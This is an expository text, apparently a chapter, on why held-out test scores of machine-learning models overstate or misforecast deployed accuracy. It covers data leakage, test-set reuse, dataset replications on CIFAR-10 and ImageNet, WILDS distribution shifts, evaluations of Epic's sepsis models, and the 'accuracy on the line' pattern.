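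An earlier draft, *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021), describes how the errors arose. In one paper's test set, more than 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables were empty in every row. The researchers filled the gaps with a program that used the training and test data together, including the test labels. The program copied the training set's correlations between the variables and war into the test set, and the models scored well by using those correlations. Two other papers reused a dataset filled in for the first paper, so they had the same problem. The fourth paper gave its models variables that recorded civil wars in other datasets. Kapoor and Narayanan found these errors only by reading the code, because none was visible in the text of the papers.

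### Shifts inside the dataset

A random split can also hide a shift that is already in the data. Forest researchers measure trees in clusters of nearby plots and then use a model to map the large areas between the clusters. A random split tests the model on map squares near the plots, but the map also covers squares far from any plot.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) measured the difference this makes. They combined data on 11.8 million trees, from more than 190,000 plots in five central African countries, into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They trained a random forest to predict each square's biomass, the weight of its trees per hectare, from nine satellite variables and 27 climate and terrain variables. Their main measure was R², the share of the variation in biomass that the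 predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

Ploton and colleagues first divided the squares at random into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, training on the other nine. They then repeated the test with 44 geographical clusters instead of random parts.

| Method | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
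|---|---|---|
| Random split into 10 parts | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Split into 44 geographical clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always guessing the average | – | 82 |

In a further test on 1,000 squares, they removed all training squares within a certain distance of each test square. R² was 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 at a distance of 50 km, and close to zero beyond 100 km.

The score was too high because biomass is similar in squares up to about 120 km apart. The satellite and climate variables contained little information about biomass itself, but they could be used to locate a square to within about 25 km, so the model could in effect look up the biomass of nearby squares. A model given only the coordinates did about as well. Similarly, the pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues could use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis.

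The random split gives a fair estimate for squares as close to a plot as the test squares were, and the split by cluster is probably too pessimistic for those squares. For a remote region, the random split is badly misleading. The relevant figure depends on how far the squares to be mapped are from the training data, so Ploton and colleagues also mapped the R² to expect at each location.

Tables of customers or sellers have the same problem. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for models that read a labelled table and make predictions for new rows without further training. A marketplace could use such a model to sort listings into product categories, and a detector would flag any listing whose category is missing from the table. A good detector should accept a listing from a new seller in a known category, but a random split rarely tests this, because most sellers in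 the test set also appear in the table.

Wu and colleagues ran pairs of trials that used the same rows from unknown categories but different rows from known categories. In one trial, the known rows came from familiar sellers or other familiar groups, and in the other they came from new groups. On six tasks, familiar groups raised the AUC of all eight detectors by 5.2 to 15.8 points out of 100 and changed the detectors' ranking. In a dataset of hand gestures, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar groups, 0.76 for gestures of an unknown type, and 0.51 for known gestures from new groups. The model was therefore typically less confident about known gestures from new groups than about the unknown gestures it was supposed to flag.

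These figures measure the detection of unknown categories, and the effect on ordinary accuracy could be larger or smaller. *Beyond IID* (2026), the source of the six tasks, compared suitable and unsuitable splits for ordinary prediction on two datasets with groups. The unsuitable splits distorted both the scores and the ranking of the models. The agreement between the rankings from the two kinds of split was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If there were no ties, about a quarter of the pairs of models swapped places in the first dataset and a fifth in the second.

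### The best of many scores

Even a split without leakage gives too high a score if the developers test many models and report the best result. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developers test each on the same 1,000 examples. Each score is unbiased, with a standard error of 0.95 points. If the models make their mistakes independently, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, or about 92.4%. The extra 2.4 points are due to chance, so on a new test set the same model would score 90% on average.

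Real models tend to fail on the same examples, which makes the best score less inflated, because an example that every model gets wrong gives none of them a lead. The next table gives the expected excess of the best score, in points, on 1,000 test examples. Each column assumes a different chance that one model is wrong on an example that another model got wrong. For independent models with 90% accuracy, that chance is 10%.

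| Models tested | 10% (independent) | 55% | 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) is named after this effect. A test set ten times as large would reduce the values in the independent column by about as much as the 91% overlap does. The excess is also smaller if one model is really better than the rest, because that model will usually score highest because it is better.

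If the developers design all their models before testing any, Hoeffding's inequality still gives a useful guarantee. The margin for k models is √(ln(40k) / (2n)), so with n = 10,000 test examples it grows only from 1.4 points for one model to 3.0 points for a million. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that the greater worry is adaptive reuse, in which the developers see earlier models' scores before designing the next one. They learn a little about the test set from each score and can build this into the next model without meaning to.

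In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large this effect can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with random values for 10,000 variables and a label chosen by coin toss. No model can be expected to label more than 50% of new examples of such data correctly. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. The analyst then combined the 500 variables with the strongest correlations by vote, and this model was right on more than 63% of the holdout examples.

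The result comes from adding up many small chance correlations. About 500 of the 10,000 variables pass the check by chance. Each leans towards the correct holdout label by only about 0.0153 of its standard deviation, but the check ensures that they all lean the right way. Together they lean by 500 × 0.0153, or about 7.6, against a random spread of √500, or about 22.4, which is enough for the vote to be right 63% of the time. The standard error for 10,000 examples is only half a percentage point, so a reader who didn't know about the selection would take the result as overwhelming evidence of a real effect.

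Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which keeps developers from seeing the holdout scores directly. Developers send each model to an algorithm that compares its accuracy on the training and holdout sets. If the two accuracies are within a set threshold, the algorithm returns the training accuracy, so developers learn only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. The method draws on differential privacy, a guarantee that no single record can change an output much. With random labels and a threshold of four points, it prevented the false result, although the accuracy it reported could be off by up to four points.

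Hardt (2015), a co-author, wrote in *The reusable holdout* that the permitted number of uses grows roughly as the square of the number of holdout examples. But the constants in the proof are large, so even with a budget of one, the main theorem requires about 7 million holdout examples for 1,000 models, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and said the values in the proof were not meant for direct use. The method also assumes that the holdout set comes from P, so it cannot correct for a shift.

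### How much reuse inflates scores in practice

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a large natural test of this worry. It divides each test set into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public score after every submission, and the private score decides the winner at the end. If entrants fit their models to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

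*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison for 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average differences were centred on zero and within two points in either direction, as chance alone would produce. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not made an i.i.d. split of the test set. The other four had very small test sets, one of them with about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

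Roelofs and colleagues looked more closely at the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In two of the four most popular competitions scored by accuracy, the largest of which had 35,247 submissions, the public score was off by about one point, too high in one and too low in the other. A statistical test showed more gaps than chance would explain, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples, and they think distribution shift may be the more pressing problem. Hardt, who also co-authored this study, had described unreliable leaderboards as common in such competitions in 2015.

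A controlled experiment supports this. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing a model's settings by its test score. They note that the developers of several well-known systems, including BERT, have chosen settings on the same data they used for their reported results. The experiment covered eight model designs on each of five tasks, with 30 runs per combination and 30 random settings per run. The researchers then compared the test accuracy of the setting that scored best on the test set with that of the setting that scored best on the validation set.

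Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, where all the runs drew on a pool of 60,000 pictures, and by as much as 2.8 points on a language task with only 2,767 examples in total. When the researchers treated every design the same way, the best design did not change on any of the five tasks. But when they chose on the test set for one design and on the validation set for its rivals, 18 of the 40 designs moved up in the ranking.

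The experiment addresses only part of the concern, since each setting was random and did not depend on earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues expect that manual tuning or smarter search methods could inflate the score more. Developers also reuse validation sets heavily, by design. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning (harm from too much tuning on the validation set) in about 60% of the tuning runs it analysed.

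## How large is the drop in measured cases?

Measured drops range from zero to more than 20 percentage points. Distribution shift explains only part of the largest drops, because the held-out test and the later test often differ in other ways. For example, the later test's examples may be harder for any model, or the people who ran it may have defined the right answer differently.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

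In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and measured the drop in accuracy. The conditions were almost ideal, since the new images should have been about as easy to classify as the old ones.

CIFAR-10's creators took its pictures from a larger collection called Tiny Images and paid students to check the labels. Recht and colleagues returned to Tiny Images, matched the mix of search keywords within each class, and had two graduate students from their own team label the pictures under the original instructions. The resulting set has 2,000 pictures. For ImageNet, they collected candidates uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr in about the same period as the originals. As the original project had done, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the labels. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 pictures, ten for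 each class. Both new sets are small compared with the originals, which reduces the risk that they had to include harder pictures the first projects had left behind.

The models lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Here are some of them, with accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
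| CIFAR-10 | Best model of the time | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model of the time | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Even the smallest of these drops nearly tripled the model's error rate, from 1.6% to 4.5%. A looser measure used on ImageNet counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the model's five best guesses. By that measure, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

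These drops are too large to be sampling noise. Reuse of the old test sets is also an unlikely explanation, because the later, more heavily tuned models did not lose more than the earlier ones, and the models with the highest original scores tended to lose the least. Each additional point on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues point out that this does not exclude a kind of overfitting that affects every model equally. They also retuned the models and trained them on part of the new data, but neither explained the size of the drop.

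That left the way people had chosen the pictures. For ImageNet, a worker saw a grid of 48 candidates for one class, such as goldfish, and ticked the ones that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share who ticked it. The grids also contained pictures from the original test set, whose average selection frequency was 0.71. Recht and colleagues then used three rules to assemble test sets from the same pool of candidates, and removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

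| Rule for choosing ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take any with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the ten with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The drops of 11 to 14 points come from the first set, which was meant to copy the original most closely. All three sets have correct labels, and on average more than 70% of the workers ticked the pictures in each, yet the models' average accuracy differs by almost 14 points between the first and third sets. That gap is about as large as the one between the best and worst convolutional networks (the standard type of image model at the time) developed since AlexNet. People seem less sensitive to the change. In a small test with the CIFAR-10 pictures that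 models most often got wrong, people were about as accurate on the new pictures as on the old ones.

The first row of the table is still puzzling, because its pictures had a slightly higher selection frequency than the originals and so should have been no harder by this measure.

### Noise in the choice of pictures

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to chance in the workers' answers. They explain the problem with coins. Suppose you have some rigged coins that always land heads, and you want to find fair coins that match them. You flip each fair coin ten times and keep those that land heads every time, which about one in 1,024 will do. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time in future flips. You can't detect this from the ten flips you used to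 choose them, so you would have to flip them again.

If seven out of ten workers tick a picture, its true selection frequency (the share of all possible workers who would tick it) may be higher or lower than 0.7. Flickr candidates tend to have lower true frequencies because nobody has filtered them yet, so a measured score of 0.7 is often too high. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a similar check, so the same score is less likely to be too high for them. Matching the two sets by measured score therefore pairs ImageNet pictures with Flickr pictures that are typically a little harder to recognize.

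Engstrom and colleagues calculated the size of the effect in a simplified model. With n workers per picture, a share c / (n + c) of the matched set has the selection frequencies of unfiltered Flickr pictures, and the rest has the intended frequencies. The constant c is larger when the candidates' true frequencies are closer together. In their illustration c is 4, so 29% of the matched set is no better than unfiltered pictures with ten workers per picture, and 9% with forty.

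Engstrom and colleagues then measured the selection frequencies again, with forty new workers for each picture and with old and new pictures mixed in the same grids. The average was 85.2% for the original ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for the replication, so the replication went from two points ahead to more than four behind. Both averages are higher than in 2019, probably because the new workers had better records. The bias also shows up in the 2019 data alone. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is the cause.

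The last step was to estimate how accurate the models would be on the new pictures if these had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting the pictures by the new measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Even with forty workers, the measurements were still somewhat noisy, and a standard correction for the noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical method that models the noise explicitly gave a drop of 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5.

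These corrections change the explanation of the drop but not the models' accuracy on the new pictures. About 8.1 of the 11.7 points come from a shift towards pictures that fewer people recognize, and a deployed model may well be given such pictures too. The other 3.6 points could come from another difference between the two sets of pictures or from reuse of the old test set. Some could also come from noise that the correction leaves out, since some workers tick more readily than others. Workers' standards may also have changed. The original pictures had satisfied workers in both periods, but the new ones had satisfied only the later workers.

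The correction also weakens one argument against test reuse as the cause of the drop. With it applied, each additional point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test corresponds to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so there is no longer clear evidence that better models lose less. But they don't lose more either, as they would if overfitting to the old test were growing.

### New hospitals, cameras and code

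The replications kept the new data as close to the old as possible, but a deployed model is often used at a new hospital or with a new group of users. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with these larger shifts. The table shows six of them, with all numbers in percentages. The last column gives the data used to train the model for the ID result.

| Dataset and task | What is new in the OOD test set | ID result | OOD result | Gap, in points | Training data for the ID result |
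|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: detect tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | Same as for OOD |
| iWildCam: name the animal in a photo | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | Same as for OOD |
| Py150: complete a line of code | Code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 | Same as for OOD |
| FMoW: classify land use from satellite images | Years | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | Includes OOD domains |
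| GlobalWheat: find wheat heads in photos | Places and times | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 | Includes OOD domains |
| RxRx1: identify a genetic change from cell images | Experimental batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 | Includes OOD domains |

Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which standard models lost a lot of performance and left out others they had examined, so these drops are not typical.

The rows also use different measures. Camelyon17 and RxRx1 use plain accuracy, but the FMoW result is for the region where the model did worst, and the Py150 result covers only class and method names. iWildCam uses macro F1. A species' F1 score combines the share of its photos that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are right. Macro F1 averages these scores over all species, so a rare species such as the ocelot counts as much as a common one such as the turkey.

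The size of the drop depends heavily on the measure, and also on the cameras. On the same iWildCam test photos, plain accuracy fell only 4.1 points, from 75.7% to 71.6%, because common animals and empty photos make up most of the total. On a second group of unfamiliar cameras, which the researchers used for choosing settings, the same model's accuracy fell about 20 points, from 82.5% on a matching set from familiar cameras to 62.7%. The two drops differ partly because the share of empty photos varies from camera to camera.

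### Harder data and unfamiliar data

Accuracy can drop between P and Q because the examples from Q are harder, even if the training data are perfectly suitable. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on photos of wheat fields in Europe and tested on photos of fields in North America. Farmers in some regions sow wheat more densely, which makes individual heads harder to pick out. If the North American fields were the harder ones, a model would do worse on them even if all its training photos had come from North America.

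Koh and colleagues therefore argue for keeping the evaluation data fixed and changing only the training data. The proper baseline for a model's score on Q is the score on Q of a model trained on Q. In the notation of the two-hospital example, where h_P and h_Q are the best models for P and Q, the usual comparison splits into two parts:

err_Q(h_P) − err_P(h_P) = [err_Q(h_P) − err_Q(h_Q)] + [err_Q(h_Q) − err_P(h_P)]

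The first bracket is the extra error from training on the wrong distribution. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two distributions. In that example, the model trained at the hospital with difficult patients had an error rate 8 points lower at the other hospital, because easier patients lowered the error by 15 points and training at the wrong hospital raised it by 7.

A hospital that wants to know how often a model will be wrong needs the whole difference, but a developer deciding whether to collect training data from that hospital needs the first bracket, because new data cannot make the patients easier to diagnose.

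Measuring the first bracket takes as much labelled data from Q as the developers had from P, and none of the ten datasets had enough. For several of them, Koh and colleagues instead replaced some of the training data with data from Q and tested on the remaining data from Q, as in the last three rows of the table. This probably understates the drop caused by the shift, because the comparison model has to fit both distributions at once. For iWildCam and Py150, they judged that ordinary held-out data was adequate because they had divided hundreds of cameras and thousands of code repositories at random, so neither side should be harder than the other.

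The size of the drop on Camelyon17 depends on the baseline. The dataset's images are small patches from fifty microscope slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model trained on three hospitals and was tested on the one whose patches looked most unlike the rest. The 93.2% baseline comes from patches on the same thirty slides as the training patches, so it probably includes some leakage. The test hospital's own slides provide a better comparison. When Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. At least 12 of the 23 points therefore seem to come from unfamiliar data. The remaining points could come from leakage, harder slides, or having only one slide from the test hospital to learn from.

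Accuracy at the test hospital also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across copies of the model that differed only in random seed. At the fourth hospital, which the researchers used to choose settings, average accuracy was 84.9%. A developer who had tested only there would have expected a drop of about 8 points instead of 23.

### Shifts with little or no drop

The benchmark contains only datasets with large drops, but Koh and colleagues also describe the datasets they left out. In one of them, a model predicted the star rating of an Amazon review from its text. It trained on reviews from 2000 to 2013 and was right on 76.0% of reviews from 2014 to 2018. Models trained on reviews from the later years were at most 1.1 points better in any year. In the same experiment with Yelp reviews, the largest difference was about 3 points.

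The Yelp result also shows why the baseline matters. The model was right on 71.4% of its own training reviews and 76.0% of the later ones because the later reviews were easier. It still did slightly worse on the later reviews than a model trained on recent data, a gap that comparing its own two scores would hide.

Results varied across product categories. A model trained on Amazon reviews of books, films, home goods and electronics was right on 75.4% of new reviews in those four categories. In categories absent from its training data, it was right on 91.2% of gift card reviews, 69.4% of luxury beauty reviews and 75.2% of clothing reviews. A model trained on clothing reviews reached 83.0% on clothing, so the shift lowered accuracy there by almost 8 points, a loss hidden because clothing reviews were easier. The loss was 2 points for pet supplies and small or absent for most other categories.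 Some of the comparison models had less training data, however, so the true loss could be higher.

On photos taken from cars, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.7% when the photos shifted from a mix of day and night to night alone. The task was only to name the kinds of object in each photo, such as cars or traffic lights. A shift from New York to California lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Other researchers had found that models do worse at night when they must mark exactly where each object is, so whether a shift does harm can depend on the task.

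A model can do much worse for one group than another even when it has enough suitable training data for both. Koh and colleagues examined records of New York's "stop-and-frisk" policy, under which police officers stopped pedestrians they suspected of carrying a weapon. Their model predicted from the officer's form whether the pedestrian had one, and they set its threshold so that it found 60% of all the weapons. Of the white pedestrians it flagged, 36.2% had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians. A shortage of suitable training data does not seem to explain this difference, because Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops, and a model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better for them (13.1%). Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. They oppose the policy and any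 automated version of it.

Chance can also look like a shift. A model's accuracy averaged 71.5% across Yelp reviewers who were absent from its training data, but it was 56.0% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, meaning that 90% of reviewers had higher accuracy. Each reviewer had only 25 reviews in the test. If the model had been equally accurate for everybody, chance would have put the tenth percentile at 60.1%, so only about 4 points of the 15.5-point gap reflect real differences between reviewers.

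### A sepsis model in use

Hospitals have also measured products already in use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that estimates every patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged patients in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

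Much of this difference probably comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to the official ones and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients. The change in definition alone could therefore have lowered the score, even if Michigan's patients had been like Epic's.

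*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions another possible cause, the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. If an order for antibiotics also marks the start of sepsis, a model can score well by recognizing patients whom doctors are already treating. Such a predictor resembles the illegitimate features in Kapoor and Narayanan's list of leakage types.

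Some other Epic tools have had large drops and others small ones. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies with outside tests of Epic's prediction models and pools the results for each tool that had more than one study.

| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside studies | Drop |
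|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.11 to 0.18 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Sudden deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Unlike the WILDS datasets, these tools were not chosen for their drops, although researchers may be more likely to test a tool and publish the results when they suspect a problem. AUC also varied widely between sites. The deterioration tool had almost no drop on average, but its AUC was 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients and 0.85 in one hospital in the Yale New Haven system. Some of the end-of-life tool's drop probably comes from the choice of patients, because it is harder to rank patients by risk when nearly all of them are seriously ill. Two of its three outside studies included only people with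 cancer and found AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, whereas the third, with more than 215,000 older adults, found 0.82.

### The updated sepsis model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records before using it. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organizations still used the first. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, starting when each system switched to it. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86.

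| Health system | AUC in use | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Only Michigan's figure is below Epic's range, by 0.01, and two are well above it. The first version, still running in the background, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, lower than the second version's at every site. The score did better where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Those cases are probably easier to predict than ones that develop later in a hospital stay.

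This model may have avoided the usual drop because all four systems had adjusted it to their own patients, so its training data already included examples from something close to Q. Wong and colleagues therefore cannot say how it would have done without the adjustment. The study may also somewhat overstate the model's performance. The alerts were live, and a doctor who sees an alert may order the tests and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis, although the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

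The hospitals also had to set their own thresholds, even with a good AUC. Catching 60% of the cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many cases or received far more alerts than it expected.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Clinicians could not see the scores, so the scores could not influence their decisions. The AUC was 0.86, the top of Epic's range, when each hospital stay counted once. When the researchers evaluated the same model's predictions hour by hour for the same patients, the AUC was 0.62.

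The two calculations measure different things. The first uses one score per stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore ignores false alarms earlier in a septic patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alarm, since half of them left within 4.7 hours, while the typical patient with sepsis stayed for almost seven days. For each hour after admission, the second calculation takes each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checks whether sepsis began within the next eight. It then averages the results over all the hours. At the threshold that Epic recommends as a starting point, the first calculation gave 6 false alerts for every true one, and the second gave 24.

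The second calculation is closer to what a doctor or nurse experiences, because alerts arrive throughout a stay, but its result depends on details such as the length of the prediction window. When Wong and colleagues evaluated individual predictions over the following twelve hours, they found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85, so the drop was much smaller. A hospital that compares its own result with a developer's has to check that both used the same calculation, or it may mistake a difference in method for a drop in performance.

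## Do better held-out scores still mean better deployed models?

People use held-out scores both to forecast accuracy and to choose between models, and a score that is a poor forecast can still lead to the right choice. Suppose a clinic buys a model with a test accuracy of 90% over one with 85%, and both models lose 12 points on the clinic's own patients. The clinic gets 78% instead of the 90% it expected, but it has still bought the better model. The choice is correct as long as the model with the higher A(P) also has the higher A(Q), even if A(Q) is too far from A(P) for the score to be a good forecast.

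Evidence suggests that held-out scores predict how models rank under distribution shift much better than they predict the models' accuracy, at least for the shifts researchers have tested. Researchers disagree about whether those shifts resemble the ones deployed models encounter.

### Thousands of models on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models, ranging from logistic regression to recent neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution (ID) and on one or more test sets from other distributions (OOD). For each pair of ID and OOD test sets, they plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, with one point per model. For most pairs, the points lay close to a rising line, so models with higher ID accuracy generally had higher OOD accuracy too.

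The table gives R² for each line's predictions of OOD accuracy. "Pretrained" networks had first trained on ImageNet.

| Training data | OOD test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The new pictures of Recht and colleagues (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The new pictures of Recht and colleagues | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
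| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | Unfamiliar cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | Unfamiliar cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a network's size or settings, stopping its training early, or training it on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 data changed its ID and OOD accuracy but kept it on the same line. Miller and colleagues concluded that improving ID accuracy reliably improves OOD accuracy on such shifts, though they left open whether this is the best way to improve OOD accuracy.

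The pattern also appears with text. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) describes new tests for models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. When the new passages came from other kinds of text, every model lost a good deal of accuracy, but the old and new scores again lay on a line, and the models often ranked in the same order.

### From a score to a prediction

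The lines are straighter when accuracy is plotted on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so the probit of 50% is 0, that of 84.1% is 1, and that of 97.7% is 2. Going from 50% to 51% raises the probit by 0.025, and going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.27, about eleven times as much. This suits accuracy because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes only one error in fifty.

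Two of the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues tested show the difference:

| Model | Old test set | Probit | New test set | Probit | Drop, in points | Drop, in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 85.6% | 1.06 | 73.1% | 0.62 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| Best model of the time | 98.4% | 2.14 | 95.5% | 1.70 | 2.9 | 0.45 |

The older method lost four times as many percentage points as the best model, but both lost the same amount on the probit scale. A line through these two models on that scale therefore predicts a model's new score by subtracting 0.45 from the probit of its old score and converting the result back to a percentage. The Wide ResNet in the same study scored 95.9% on the old test set, which is a probit of 1.74. Subtracting 0.45 gives 1.29, or 90.2%, and its measured accuracy on the new pictures was 89.7%. A line through the raw percentages would have predicted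 91.1%.

A developer could use such a line to predict a model's accuracy on Q, but only after testing several models on labelled data from Q. Without those labels, the developer doesn't know how far the line lies below the line of equal accuracy, and can use held-out scores only to choose between models.

A high R² across models whose accuracies differ by tens of points does not show that the old test ranks similar models reliably. On one of the new ImageNet test sets, Recht and colleagues found that none of the twelve best models moved by more than one place in top-5 accuracy. But four pairs of neighbours swapped places, and the models in each pair had been within 0.1 points of each other on the old test set. For models that close, the old scores were little better than chance at predicting which would do better on the new set.

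### Why there might be a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified setting in which the line follows from the geometry. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. In training, the inputs of class y have a normal distribution centred on yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier answers with the sign of a weighted sum θ·x. Writing Φ for the function that turns a probit back into an accuracy, the classifier's ID accuracy is Φ(m), where

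m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

is the distance from a class's centre to the decision boundary, in standard deviations. The probit of its accuracy is therefore m.

Now suppose the shift rescales the centre by α, moves it by β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. Substituting the new centre, αμ + βΔ, and the new spread, γσ, gives

probit(OOD) = (α/γ) × probit(ID) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

The term with α/γ is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier, and the other term is each classifier's deviation from that line. A random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the deviation shrinks as the number of input variables grows. With 100,000 variables and β/(γσ) = 0.5, the theorem implies that the deviation is below 0.0043 probits with 95% probability, or less than 0.2 points of accuracy.

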